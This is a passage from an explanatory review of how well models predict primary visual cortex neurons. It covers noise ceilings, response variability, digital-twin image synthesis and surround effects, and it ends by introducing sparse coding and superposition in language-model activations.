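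Other studies apply stricter filters. Antolík and colleagues calculated variance explained only for the 70 least noisy of their 260 neurons. Du and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice while showing 32,440 to 52,868 images. They tested large networks and small models of single neurons only on the 14,504 neurons (49 percent) that responded reliably to 500 repeated test images, so their scores for variance explained do not cover the rest.

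Filtering neurons by reliability is reasonable, but filtering them by how well the model predicts them is more of a problem, because the average score of the remaining neurons then partly reflects the filter. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used a digital twin to compare the tuning of connected neurons. They required a noise limit above 0.4 and a correlation above 0.2 between the model's predictions and the recorded responses. Of 4,811 neurons on the receiving end of the connections they studied, 3,920 passed. This filter makes sense for a study of wiring, which needs neurons that the model describes well.

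The scores from Kindel and colleagues can also replace the score of zero that the 85 percent assumes for neurons experimenters had missed. Suppose that experimenters sample 40 percent of V1, that models explain 48 percent of the variance in those neurons, and that they explain 8 percent in the quieter remainder, as in the slow group. Then

0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.24

This leaves about 76 percent unexplained. The true figure could be lower, because the noise correction makes the slow neurons look less predictable than they are. It could also be higher, because neurons that fire too rarely to be found with an electrode may be harder to predict than the slow neurons in this sample.

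## What makes V1 neurons vary when the image stays the same?

The scores for digital twins leave out the part of a neuron's response that changes from one showing of an image to the next. In the earlier noise-correction example, that part made up three quarters of the neuron's single-trial variance. Some of this variation depends on things an experimenter can measure, such as the state of the surrounding cortex, and one theory holds that V1 uses it to represent uncertainty about the scene. Physiologists long treated it as a disturbance and averaged it away.

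### Most of the input comes from the cortex

In Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme, a simple cell gets its receptive field from a row of LGN cells. Yet LGN axons form few of the synapses even in layer 4, the layer of V1 where most of these axons end. In *The Proportion of Synapses Formed by the Axons of the Lateral Geniculate*, da Costa and Martin (2009) estimated from four cats that LGN axons form 6 percent of the layer's asymmetric synapses, the type that is usually excitatory. They injected a tracer into the LGN, which the axons carried to the cortex, and counted labelled and unlabelled synapses under an electron microscope. They used pairs of thin sections because counting synapses in single sections, as earlier researchers had done, favours large synapses. They also estimated what fraction of LGN cells had taken up the tracer and corrected for the rest.

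Most older estimates of the LGN's share of excitatory synapses in the cat were below 10 percent, with one outlier at 28. Counts in monkeys gave 7 to 9 percent, but newer three-dimensional microscopy in primates found about 15 percent in one of the two main pathways from the LGN and 20 percent in the other. Even by the highest estimate, most excitatory synapses come from other sources, and da Costa and Martin think that in the cat these are mainly other V1 neurons.

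The number of synapses an input forms on a neuron is a poor measure of its influence. Olshausen's 2004 slides cite an experiment by Chung and Ferster in which LGN input produced less than 35 percent of a V1 neuron's response. If LGN axons form 6 percent of the excitatory synapses and produce 35 percent of the response, each LGN synapse has about eight times the effect of another excitatory synapse.

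In the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen and Field's estimate is that roughly 60 to 80 percent of the response variance of a layer 4 neuron depends on other V1 neurons or on other inputs from outside the LGN. The range probably combines two figures in Olshausen's slides. One is the 65 percent or more that remains after Chung and Ferster's 35, and the other is a figure of 80 percent for the effect of ongoing activity in the cortex. But the first concerns the size of a response and the second concerns its variance, and the two can differ completely. Suppose the LGN supplies an input T, and the cortex amplifies it by adding 2T:

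response = T + 2T = 3T

The LGN then supplies a third of the response, but T still predicts all of the variance. V1 neurons could therefore get most of their input from one another without lowering the noise ceiling, because their neighbours respond to the image too. The ceiling falls only if the input from neighbours changes while the image stays the same.

### Activity that was there before the image

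The 80 percent figure comes from an experiment on changes of this kind. In *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity*, Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues (1996) stained the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats with a dye sensitive to the voltage across cell membranes. They filmed patterns of activity sweeping across the cortex, with and without a stimulus, while using electrodes to record the spikes of single neurons and the local field potential, a voltage that many nearby cells produce together.

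The cortex was active before the stimulus arrived, and this activity differed from trial to trial. Arieli and colleagues found that a simple sum reproduced the response on a single trial fairly well:

single-trial response ≈ average response to the stimulus + ongoing activity at its onset

They concluded that the part evoked by the stimulus was apparently deterministic, and that the variability came from the ongoing activity.

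In his slides, Olshausen takes this result to mean that ongoing activity can account for 80 percent of an individual V1 neuron's response variance. The experiment gives limited support for that claim, because the dye signal pools the voltages of many cells, including changes too small to cause spikes, and a pooled voltage is easier to predict than one cell's spikes. Anaesthesia can also produce large, slow waves of activity that an alert animal lacks.

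The share of variance that comes from ongoing activity also depends on the stimuli, so it can't be a fixed property of V1. If ongoing activity contributes a variance of 4 and the responses to a set of images contribute 1, ongoing activity accounts for 80 percent of the total. With images that evoke more varied responses and contribute 4, it accounts for 50 percent.

Variance across trials also usually drops when a stimulus appears. If ongoing activity were simply added to the response, the variance would be the same with and without a stimulus, so ongoing activity and the response must interact.

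The amount of image-independent activity also seems to differ between layers. In Köster and Olshausen's cat recordings, among cells that fired more than once a second during the film, models predicted single-trial spikes noticeably better than chance in 62 percent of cells in layer 4, 44 percent in layers 2 and 3, 29 percent in layer 5 and 8 percent in layer 6. Poor predictions can mean that the model was wrong for the cell, but the deep cells' responses were also less consistent from one showing to the next.

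### Running, whisking and looking around

In awake mice, some of this activity varies with the animal's movements. Running affects the firing rate of nearly half the cells in mouse V1, according to *Illusory Essences*, an article on theory in psychology. In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues imaged more than 10,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex while filming the animal's face. The neurons' spontaneous activity varied along many independent dimensions. Facial movements predicted part of this activity, and more of it than running speed or pupil size did alone. The activity continued when images appeared, and the responses to the images added to it along mostly different dimensions.

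The same year, Simon Musall, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported a similar result in mice performing a trained task. Movements predicted cortical activity better than task events did, and the most predictive movements were ones the task did not require. Many of them occurred at different moments on different trials, so averaging over trials would have hidden their effects, and the remaining variation would have looked like noise.

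The results were different in monkeys. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* (2023), Bharath Talluri, Incheol Kang and colleagues filmed the faces and bodies of macaques while recording from V1 and two neighbouring areas. Neural activity was associated with the animals' movements, but most of the association disappeared when the researchers accounted for how movements, especially of the eyes, change the image on the retina.

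This matters for the noise ceiling as well as for theories of movement. If a monkey's gaze drifts between two showings of a photograph, the retinal image changes. Part of what the formulas count as noise is then a response to the retinal image, which a model could predict if given the eye position. The perspective module in the digital twin of Wang and colleagues uses eye position in this way for mice.

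Movement cannot be the whole explanation, since Arieli and colleagues found that responses still varied from trial to trial in anaesthetised cats.

### Random spikes and a shared gain

One can also divide up the variability without knowing its causes. Robbe Goris, Anthony Movshon and Eero Simoncelli did this in *Partitioning neuronal variability* (2014). In their model, the image sets an expected spike count μ, a gain G multiplies it, and the neuron fires at random (as a Poisson process) at the resulting rate. The gain averages 1 but fluctuates from trial to trial with variance σ². For repeats of one image, the variance of the count is then

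variance = μ + σ²μ²

The first term is the randomness of the spikes, and the second comes from the gain. The table uses σ² = 0.1.

| Expected count μ | Variance from random spikes | Variance from gain | Share due to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 80% |

The more strongly an image drives a neuron, the larger the share of the neuron's variability that is due to gain. If two neurons have the same expected count and always have the same gain, the last column is also the correlation between their counts across repeats. This explains why correlations between neurons tend to rise with firing rate even if the connection between them hasn't changed.

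Goris and colleagues found that the model fitted macaque neurons well in the LGN, V1 and two later visual areas. Changes in gain accounted for a large part of the variability. These changes lasted from one trial to the next, were correlated between neurons, and became stronger from the LGN to the later areas. The model does not specify their source, which could be arousal, attention, adaptation or something else.

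A cell that averages the counts of 100 neurons with μ = 10 reduces the variance due to spike randomness from 10 to 0.1, but if the neurons share a gain, the variance due to the gain stays at 10. A shared gain doesn't change the ratios between the neurons' expected counts, however. If one neuron's expected count is twice another's, it remains twice as large whether the gain is 0.8 or 1.2. Later areas could therefore use the ratios to estimate orientation regardless of the gain, though contrast would be harder to estimate.

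Together with Stringer's result, this supports the view that some of the variability is chance and some is information about the animal's state or behaviour that V1 carries alongside its response to the image, in a form the rest of the brain could separate out.

### Variability as uncertainty

The neural sampling hypothesis proposes that this variability plays a role in vision. An image rarely determines what is in the scene, so the visual system has to consider a range of interpretations, some more probable than others. According to the hypothesis, a V1 neuron's activity at any moment is one value drawn from that range. Its average response then represents the best estimate of a feature, and the spread of its responses represents the uncertainty of that estimate.

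Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, derived a testable prediction from this idea. They assumed that an image is made of small oriented features with strengths g₁, g₂ and so on, that a modulator v scales many of them together, and that some noise η is added. What a filter on the image measures is roughly

x = v·g + η

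Suppose two filters give 6 and 12, and ignore the noise. The features then have strengths 3 and 6 if v is 2, or 2 and 4 if v is 3. If the system is uncertain about v, it will sometimes draw the first pair and sometimes the second, so both neurons' responses rise and fall together while the image stays the same. If each feature has its own modulator instead of sharing v, the two neurons vary separately.

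A larger image contains more evidence about the modulators and so reduces the uncertainty. To see what this does to the correlation between two neurons, let M be the variance due to uncertainty about the modulator, C the variance from noise that both filters pick up, and P the remaining private variance:

correlation with a shared modulator = (M + C) / (M + C + P)

correlation with separate modulators = C / (M + C + P)

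With C = P = 1, reducing M from 8 to 2 lowers the first correlation from 0.90 to 0.75 and raises the second from 0.10 to 0.25. When Farzmahdi and colleagues simulated their full model with one photograph, the first correlation similarly fell from 0.96 to 0.78 and the second rose from 0.08 to 0.28.

They tested both versions on 10,000 natural images to decide which applies to which neurons. The shared modulator described the images better when the two receptive fields overlapped, while separate modulators were generally better when the fields were apart, especially if the preferred orientations differed. Enlarging an image should therefore make neurons with nearby receptive fields less correlated and more distant pairs more correlated. They derived the direction of both effects from image statistics before fitting anything to neurons.

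They then examined V1 recordings from four anaesthetised macaques shown natural images 1° and 6.7° across. In "centred" pairs of neurons, both receptive fields lay on the small image. In "mixed" pairs, one receptive field lay outside the small image but inside the large one.

| | Small image | Large image |
|---|---|---|
| Centred pairs, example session | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mixed pairs, example session | 0.04 | 0.08 |
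| Centred pairs, all sessions | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| Mixed pairs, all sessions | 0.047 | 0.052 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction in each of the nine sessions. This consistency is more persuasive than the tiny p-values, which come from hundreds of thousands of pair-image combinations that are far from independent. Both changes are small, and the one for mixed pairs is very small. Farzmahdi and colleagues point out that they aimed to predict the direction of the changes, and that the amount of noise in their model is arbitrary.

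The result for mixed pairs matters more, because earlier models with a single modulator could explain only a fall in correlation, but it is also more open to doubt. A small image hardly drives the neuron outside it, and correlations are low when a neuron fires few spikes. Farzmahdi and colleagues corrected for this by comparing cases in which the pair had the same average spike count. But a pair firing 1 and 9 spikes has the same average as a pair firing 5 and 5. In the gain model with σ² = 0.1 and a fully shared gain, the correlation is 0.21 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. A large image that evened out the two rates could therefore raise the correlation without any change in uncertainty.

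Even if both effects are real, other accounts could explain them. Farzmahdi and colleagues note that divisive normalization would produce the same pattern if overlapping neurons had correlated denominators and distant ones did not. The sampling account offers a reason for that arrangement, whereas a normalization account would have to infer it from the data.

V1 could also represent uncertainty without sampling. In *TAVAE*, Meszéna, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick when they saw a grating at 45° and to hold back for one at 135°, then brought the second grating's orientation closer to the first's. The V1 population response, averaged over time and neurons, developed two peaks, much like the response of a model that represented uncertainty about the grating's category. This uncertainty was visible even though averaging would largely cancel random draws, and Meszéna and colleagues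 leave open whether V1 samples. Training also changed V1's response to the gratings, so the same image can evoke different responses depending on what an animal has learned to expect.

### Should this variance count as unexplained?

The 85 percent figure excludes this variance because it is based on noise-corrected scores. If the example neuron were typical and this variance were counted, even a perfect image-based model of every neuron would leave 75 percent unexplained.

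If the variability is chance or a signal about the animal's state, counting that 75 percent against a theory of vision would be misleading. Researchers can explain some of the variability, and learn something about V1, by adding running speed, pupil size or the activity of other neurons to a model. But this may not improve the model's account of how the neuron responds to the image.

On the sampling hypothesis, the image determines how widely responses spread across trials and which neurons vary together, though not the response on any one trial. The usual scores don't measure whether a model predicts these patterns. Suppose two photographs each evoke 10 spikes on average, with a variance of 10 for one and 20 for the other. A model that predicts 10 spikes for both gets a perfect score on explainable variance, even though it doesn't capture V1's greater uncertainty about the second photograph.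 Scoring models by the probability they give to the whole set of single-trial responses would reveal this omission.

Such a pair of photographs would also help choose between the two readings. If gain fluctuates independently of the image, a neuron with the same average response to both photographs should also have the same variance for both. If the variances are instead larger for images that are harder to interpret, it becomes difficult to treat the variability as a nuisance.

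## Do models that predict V1 better also explain it?

Researchers who treated V1 neurons as feature detectors hoped to give each one a short description, such as "responds to a vertical edge here". A digital twin predicts a neuron's average responses better than models built on such descriptions do, but it provides a long list of weights instead. Whether the twin also explains V1 depends partly on why the short descriptions predict less well. Researchers may have named the wrong features or ignored the context in which a feature appears. Or V1 may not detect features at all, in which case a better list of them would not help.

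### Synthesising the image a neuron prefers

Hubel and Wiesel looked for a cell's best stimulus by trying whatever they could project on a screen. A digital twin allows a much wider search because it uses up no recording time. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, carried out such a search for five awake mice. On the first day they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs while imaging more than 2,000 V1 neurons, and overnight they fitted a network to the responses. For 150 neurons per mouse, they then started from a random image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the model neuron's response. In its simplest form, each step is

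new image = old image + ε · ∂r/∂I

where r is the predicted response, ∂r/∂I lists how fast r rises as each pixel gets brighter, and ε is a small number. The image at which the response stops rising is the neuron's **most exciting input**. Over the following days, Walker and colleagues matched these images in brightness and contrast and showed them to the same neurons.

The standard model predicts what such a search should find. For a linear-nonlinear cell, r = f(K·I), so

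∂r/∂I = f′(K·I) · K

Each step of the search adds a multiple of the receptive field K, so at a fixed contrast the search ends at a picture of K. For an energy-model cell, it ends at a mixture of the cell's two filters. In both cases the result should be a Gabor patch, the usual mathematical description of a V1 receptive field, which looks like a few parallel stripes that fade towards the sides. Walker and colleagues instead obtained images with sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures and curved strokes.

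The table gives the number of neurons in the living animals that responded more strongly to their most exciting input than to a rival image, and the number for which the difference was statistically significant in either direction.

| Rival image | Neurons | Most exciting input stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
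| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the strongest evidence here against the textbook picture. Walker and colleagues used the twin to find the best Gabor patch for each neuron, and that patch still usually excited the neuron less than the image the twin predicted would excite it most. But the last three rows come from a single mouse, and all the neurons were ones that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well.

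A most exciting input is also easy to over-interpret. When Walker and colleagues used these images as linear filters, the filters predicted the neurons' responses worse than the ordinary linear receptive fields did. The image shows what excites a neuron most, but gives little information about how the response falls off as the input changes. In the model, only 1.6 percent of photographs evoked more than half of the peak response, so in ordinary viewing a neuron almost always responds far below its peak.

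### Which features, and in which animals?

If V1 neurons don't detect edges, they might detect some other small set of patterns. In *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) looked for such a set with a network that keeps eight copies of every filter, each rotated 45° from the last. Two neurons that prefer the same pattern at different orientations can then share a feature. With 16 features, the network predicted the responses of 6,005 neurons in one mouse almost as well as it did with more. For 63 percent of the neurons, a single feature carried more than half of the total weight.

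Ecker and colleagues sorted the neurons into 16 groups by their strongest feature and computed the preferred images. Some groups preferred ordinary Gabor patches, but several preferred a central spot with a crescent along one side. These images come from the model and were never shown to the mouse. Ecker and colleagues also warn against concluding that V1 contains exactly 16 types of excitatory neuron. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* supports this warning, since it found no obvious clusters when it fitted a separate small network to each mouse neuron. Describing what V1 neurons prefer, if not edges, may therefore take nearly as many features as there are neurons.

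The list may also be specific to mice. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found uneven orientation tuning within the receptive fields of mouse neurons and contrasted it with the Gabor-like fields of primates. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) synthesised the most exciting inputs for macaque V1 neurons. These were oriented edges and gratings, much as textbooks describe.

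That seems to conflict with the macaque imaging by Tang, Lee and colleagues, in which about half of the analysed cells preferred corners, curves and other complex patterns. The two studies may have described different cells. Karantzas and colleagues synthesised images mainly for neurons that respond in a graded way to many pictures, while the macaque cells Tang's group imaged responded strongly to very few. The case that researchers named the wrong features is therefore strong for mice, but for monkeys it depends on the type of neuron.

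### Excited by one feature, suppressed by another

Researchers can also search for the image that lowers a neuron's response most. Karantzas and colleagues did this for neurons in macaque V1 and V4. They kept the neurons that their digital twins predicted well (443 of 453 in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4) and computed each one's response to 1.2 million photographs. Most of these neurons (315 in V1 and 168 in V4) responded in a graded way to many images. Such neurons tended to fire even when the monkey faced a blank grey screen, so an image could lower their firing rate as well as raise it.

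The ten images that most lowered a neuron's response resembled one another about as closely as the ten that most raised it. A V1 neuron might fire fastest for one striped pattern and slowest for another that differed in orientation, stripe width and texture. Karantzas and colleagues call this **dual-feature selectivity**. The firing rate of such a neuron indicates where an image falls between two features, whereas a detector that is silent at rest can only signal how much of one feature is present. In V4, an image's similarity to the two extremes explained on average 23 percent of the variance in the graded neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4 percent for its similarity to random images. The share was lower in V1. Karantzas and colleagues found the same general arrangement when they analysed 561 V1 neurons in mice.

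Recordings support only part of this. The monkeys saw 75 test photographs during the V1 recordings, and the one that a neuron's twin ranked lowest tended to evoke a response below the neuron's resting rate. But Karantzas and colleagues did not show the monkeys the extreme images from the larger search. They checked those images with separately trained networks, which also predicted extreme responses. This makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one network, but the networks had all learned from the same recordings and could share an error.

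Suppression below the resting rate doesn't in itself contradict the standard model. Suppose that a neuron has a constant resting drive b and that divisive normalization acts on it too:

r = (b + E) / (σ² + E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ)

With b = 2 and σ² = 1, the neuron fires at a rate of 2 for a grey screen. A pattern that does not excite it (E = 0) but excites its neighbours by a total of 3 lowers the rate to 0.5. But if all neighbours count equally in the denominator, much the same patterns should suppress every neuron in the neighbourhood. The suppressive images that Karantzas and colleagues found differed between neurons, which suggests that particular features suppress each neuron. Their simulated simple and complex cells had no normalization, so it is still unclear how well a standard model with unequal weights in the denominator would reproduce the result.

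### One part fixed, one part free

A search for the single best image misses other images that evoke an equally strong response. In the four-pixel example, the energy-model cell gave a response of 16 to three different patterns, and a search would return only one of them. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore computed 20 images for each mouse V1 neuron. They made the images as different from one another as possible while requiring each to evoke at least 85 percent of the peak response in the model. For a simulated simple cell, all 20 images were the same Gabor patch, while for a simulated complex cell, the stripes shifted from image to image.

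Many real neurons fitted neither description. In one part of the receptive field, the pattern was the same in every image. In the other part, the images showed different, seemingly random crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this **bipartite invariance** because the neuron tolerates shifts of the pattern in only one part of its receptive field.

Ding and colleagues confirmed the main prediction in the animals. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75 percent of the response to the most exciting input. They also built new images by joining the fixed pattern to random pieces of the texture. These evoked 86 percent of the response to the varied images, while images with texture throughout evoked 31 percent. They had chosen neurons whose images varied a lot, which would exaggerate how common the arrangement is, but a test on randomly chosen neurons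 that the model predicted well gave similar results.

The purpose of the arrangement is less certain. Ding and colleagues suggest that it helps the mouse find the borders of objects. They ran models of 1,200 neurons on over a million crops of bird photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline. For 51 percent of neurons, the outline matched the division between the neuron's two parts better in the crops that excited the neuron most than in random crops, and for 5 percent it matched worse. In about three quarters of neurons, the part that accepts any piece of the texture also preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues tested this link to borders only in the models. If it holds in the animal, these neurons respond to what could loosely be called an edge, a change from fine to coarse texture that needs no difference in brightness.

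### What lies around the receptive field

A competing explanation is that the older models have the right features but leave out the surrounding context. When a grating is enlarged beyond a V1 neuron's receptive field, the neuron's response often falls, even though light in the outer region evokes no response by itself. This surround suppression is usually strongest when the outer stripes have the same orientation as the inner ones.

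William Vinje and Jack Gallant studied how natural surrounds affect V1 responses in awake macaques in 2000 and 2002. They showed films that imitated natural viewing and varied the picture's size from one to four times the receptive field's diameter, keeping the part inside the receptive field the same. With larger pictures, the neurons responded strongly to fewer moments of the film, and pairs of neurons responded less alike. The surround raised some responses and lowered others, and each spike carried more information about the film.

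A common measure of how sparse a neuron's responses to n images are is

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

The sparseness index S is 0 if a neuron responds equally to all the images and 1 if it responds to only one. Suppose a neuron fires 8, 6, 4 and 2 spikes to four images that fill only its receptive field, and 8, 2, 0 and 0 spikes when each image continues beyond it. S rises from 0.22 to 0.84. A model that receives only the contents of the receptive field has to make the same prediction for both versions of an image. If the two versions are equally common, its best predictions are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and it cannot explain 24 percent of the variance, however good its features are.

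Context could also make a neuron appear to detect a new feature. A neuron with an ordinary oriented receptive field and suppression beyond its two ends would respond better to a corner or a tight curve than to a long bar, so a search for its best image might well return the curve. This could explain some of the corners in the mouse images. It does not explain bipartite invariance well, though, because Ding and colleagues found no consistent relation between the position of the classical receptive field and either of the two parts.

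Digital twins can miss context because of how researchers prepare the images. In the V1 experiment of Karantzas and colleagues, the monkeys saw photographs 6.7° across, but the network received only the central 2.65°, or about 16 percent of the picture. Any effect the rest of the photograph had on a neuron counted as error. The monkeys also saw 15 images in a row without gaps, but the network processed each one as if it had appeared alone.

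Earlier images can matter as much as surrounding ones. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* describes many studies in which stimuli evoke weaker responses when they are predictable. Many researchers take this as evidence that the cortex signals errors in its own predictions. According to the paper, most of these experiments used a handful of artificial stimuli and trained observers to expect one to follow another, so it is unclear how much of the effect carries over to natural scenes, where almost anything can come next.

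### Has the network only moved the mystery?

Even if a larger network, with the surround and the recent past among its inputs, predicted every V1 neuron perfectly, we might not understand the network any better than we understand the neurons. But the network would be easier to study, because an experimenter can show it a million images and inspect every weight in it, neither of which is possible with a mouse. The searches for exciting images relied on this access, and some of their results held in the animal. They improved the description of what drives a neuron but did not establish how the cortex computes the response.

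Du and colleagues answer this more directly with small models they call minimodels. They removed parts from their networks as long as the predictions stayed equally good. A separate small model for each neuron predicted as well as a large network shared by all of them. Every model starts with the same 16 filters. A second layer combines these into an average of 32 new features for a mouse neuron and only 7 for a monkey neuron, and the model adds up the features over a patch of the image. The 16 filters look like Gabor patches and spots with surrounds, so the models still use the textbook features.

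Researchers can trace how a property arises in a model this small. Du and colleagues showed mice pieces of 16 textures and examined at which stage a model neuron begins to respond similarly to all pieces of the same texture. Very little of this tolerance arose in the two layers of filters. Most of it appeared at the last step, when the model adds up its features, and it was greater in model neurons that added them over a wider area or drew on less similar features. Du and colleagues infer that the inputs to a real V1 neuron have little of this tolerance and that the neuron creates it by combining them. Researchers could test this with sensors that show the activity of many inputs to one cell. The sceptic's complaint has less force against a model that predicts something it was not fitted to.

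However, a readable model isn't necessarily a true account of the mechanism. Du and colleagues also predict that the first layer's responses may resemble those of the LGN. This is doubtful for monkeys, because their LGN receptive fields are concentric, while many of the first-layer filters are oriented. The model may compute the right responses in a different way from the cortex.

The same doubt applies to any two models with equal scores. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, point out that two networks can make identical predictions but represent the information in different formats. Suppose a neuron's response equals a property z₁ of the image. One network has a unit equal to z₁. Another has two units, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, where z₂ is an unrelated property. Half the sum of these units is z₁, so both networks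 predict the neuron perfectly, but no single unit in the second network matches the neuron. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, and the prediction may use only one unit, the first network explains 100 percent of the neuron's variance and the second explains 50 percent.

Yerxa and colleagues applied limits of this kind to recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons responding to 450 images of textures and noise. They compared a network trained to recognise objects with one that had random weights. The random network came close to the trained one only when the prediction could draw on hundreds of units, so a score that allows unlimited units can hide a real difference between models. Two well-trained networks with equal scores might also use different formats for V1, but this comparison doesn't show that they do, because one network was random and the scores were not equal.

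They also found that a textbook model of V1 predicted these neurons substantially better than any of the learned networks they compared, despite those networks' more elaborate features. The textbook model was a fixed bank of filters with four orientations and five sizes, followed by simple-cell and complex-cell operations. However, none of the learned networks had been trained on V1 recordings, as a digital twin is, and textures and noise may favour oriented filters.

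Hubel and Wiesel also wanted to know which cells supply a neuron's input. Ding and colleagues examined this in a mouse whose visual cortex other researchers had imaged and then reconstructed under an electron microscope. They studied 19 neurons and the 570 neurons those 19 contacted. On average, the receiving neurons tolerated more variation in the image than the sending ones, which is consistent with simple cells feeding complex cells. But the increase on their index was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs whose fibres ran close together without forming a synapse, so most of it did not depend on whether the two cells were connected.

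### Surfaces instead of edges

Even if we knew the right features, the full context and the wiring diagram, we might still not know what V1's responses are for. In 2005, Olshausen and Field also argued that an animal has to deal with surfaces in a three-dimensional world, and that spots, bars and edges matter only as clues to those surfaces. A step from light to dark in an image can mark the end of an object, a shadow, a fold or a change of paint, and a local edge detector responds to all of these in the same way. Objects also hide parts of one another, so the outline of a visible patch often belongs to whatever is in front of it. On this view, V1 helps infer which surfaces produced the image, and calling its neurons edge detectors wrongly treats finding edges as their purpose.

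With this kind of inference, a neuron's response depends on what other neurons represent. In a simple example, each image has two pixels, and the system must rebuild it from the components φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and φ₃ = (0, 1) using the smallest total strength. The table compares a detector whose filter is φ₂ with a neuron that represents the inferred strength of φ₂.

| Image | Output of the filter φ₂ | Inferred strength of φ₂ |
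|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |

The filter responds to all three images. The inferring neuron is silent for the first two because another component fully accounts for them. No linear-nonlinear model can reproduce the neuron's responses at every contrast. An experimenter who tried to fit one would find a fairly clear preferred pattern and certain other patterns that suppressed the neuron for no apparent reason.

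The V1 model of Meszéna and colleagues belongs to this family. They trained it on natural images and on the gratings from their mice's task, and never fitted it to the neurons. If such a model resembles the recordings, that is better evidence that it explains V1 than the same accuracy would be in a digital twin, which has thousands of weights that can be fitted to the recordings. The model supports the idea that V1 infers something, but its components are small oriented patterns, so it doesn't show whether V1 infers surfaces.

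The direct evidence that V1 represents surfaces is modest. In 1999 Yoichi Sugita reported that some macaque V1 neurons responded to a line with a patch over its middle only when the patch appeared to lie in front of the line, so that the line could continue behind it. The following year, Hong Zhou, Howard Friedman and Rüdiger von der Heydt showed monkeys identical edges that belonged to a figure on one side or the other. The figure's side changed the responses of more than half of the neurons in V2 and V4, but only a small minority in V1. V1 may therefore do some, but not most, of the processing that identifies surfaces, and some of these effects could reach it from later areas.

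Both experiments used simple shapes. A useful test with natural scenes would keep the image inside the receptive field the same and compare two surroundings. Both would have equal contrast and the same mix of orientations, but only one would make the border inside the receptive field the edge of an object. An account based on surround suppression predicts little difference between the two responses, while the surface account predicts a clear one.

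## How much do sparse dictionaries of network activations leave out?

The two-pixel example, in which a system rebuilds an image from a few components, illustrates a theory called sparse coding. Olshausen and Field proposed it nine years before their 85 percent estimate, to explain why V1's receptive fields look the way they do. Researchers have since applied the same method to the internal activity of artificial networks, and they use "dark matter" for several different measurements of what it leaves out.

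### A dictionary learned from photographs

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of components φᵢ with strengths aᵢ. They then had a computer look for the components and strengths that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the sum of squared errors over all pixels of the rebuilt patch. The second penalises the strengths, where λ sets the size of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. For S they used log(1 + x²), and found that the absolute value |x| worked about as well. With |x| and σ = 1, strengths of (5, 0) give a penalty of 5 and strengths of (3, 4) a penalty of 7, although both have the same sum of squares. The penalty therefore favours descriptions that rely mostly on a few components.

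The computer found the best strengths for each patch while holding the components fixed, then adjusted the components after every 100 patches to reduce the remaining error. The patches measured 16 by 16 pixels and came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The 192 components started out random, but after about 400,000 patches most were small striped patterns at various positions, angles and scales. They looked much like the receptive fields of simple cells, though somewhat stubbier. Principal component analysis, which maximizes the variance its components capture but has no sparsity penalty, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of which resembled no known receptive field.

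The rebuilt patches had an error of 10 percent of the image variance, whereas the 60 to 70 percent that V1 models missed in 2005 was explainable variance in neurons' responses. Olshausen and Field compared the components with neurons only by their shape and tuning. Even a dictionary that rebuilt every photograph perfectly could fail to predict when any neuron fires.

The 1996 dictionary had fewer components than a patch has pixels. In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field examined dictionaries with more components than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of components can then rebuild the same image, and the penalty selects a sparse one. Artificial networks appear to need dictionaries of this kind.

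### Why use a dictionary on an artificial network?

A language model processes text as a series of short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which it uses to compute the vector at the next layer. Many units in such a network respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. This makes it hard to study the network as Hubel and Wiesel studied visual cortex, by finding out what each unit responds to.

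One proposed explanation is **superposition**, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A single number h can carry two features if both are rarely active. Suppose the network sets h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, and this reading fails only when both are active at once. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a readout with a threshold recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare enough. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

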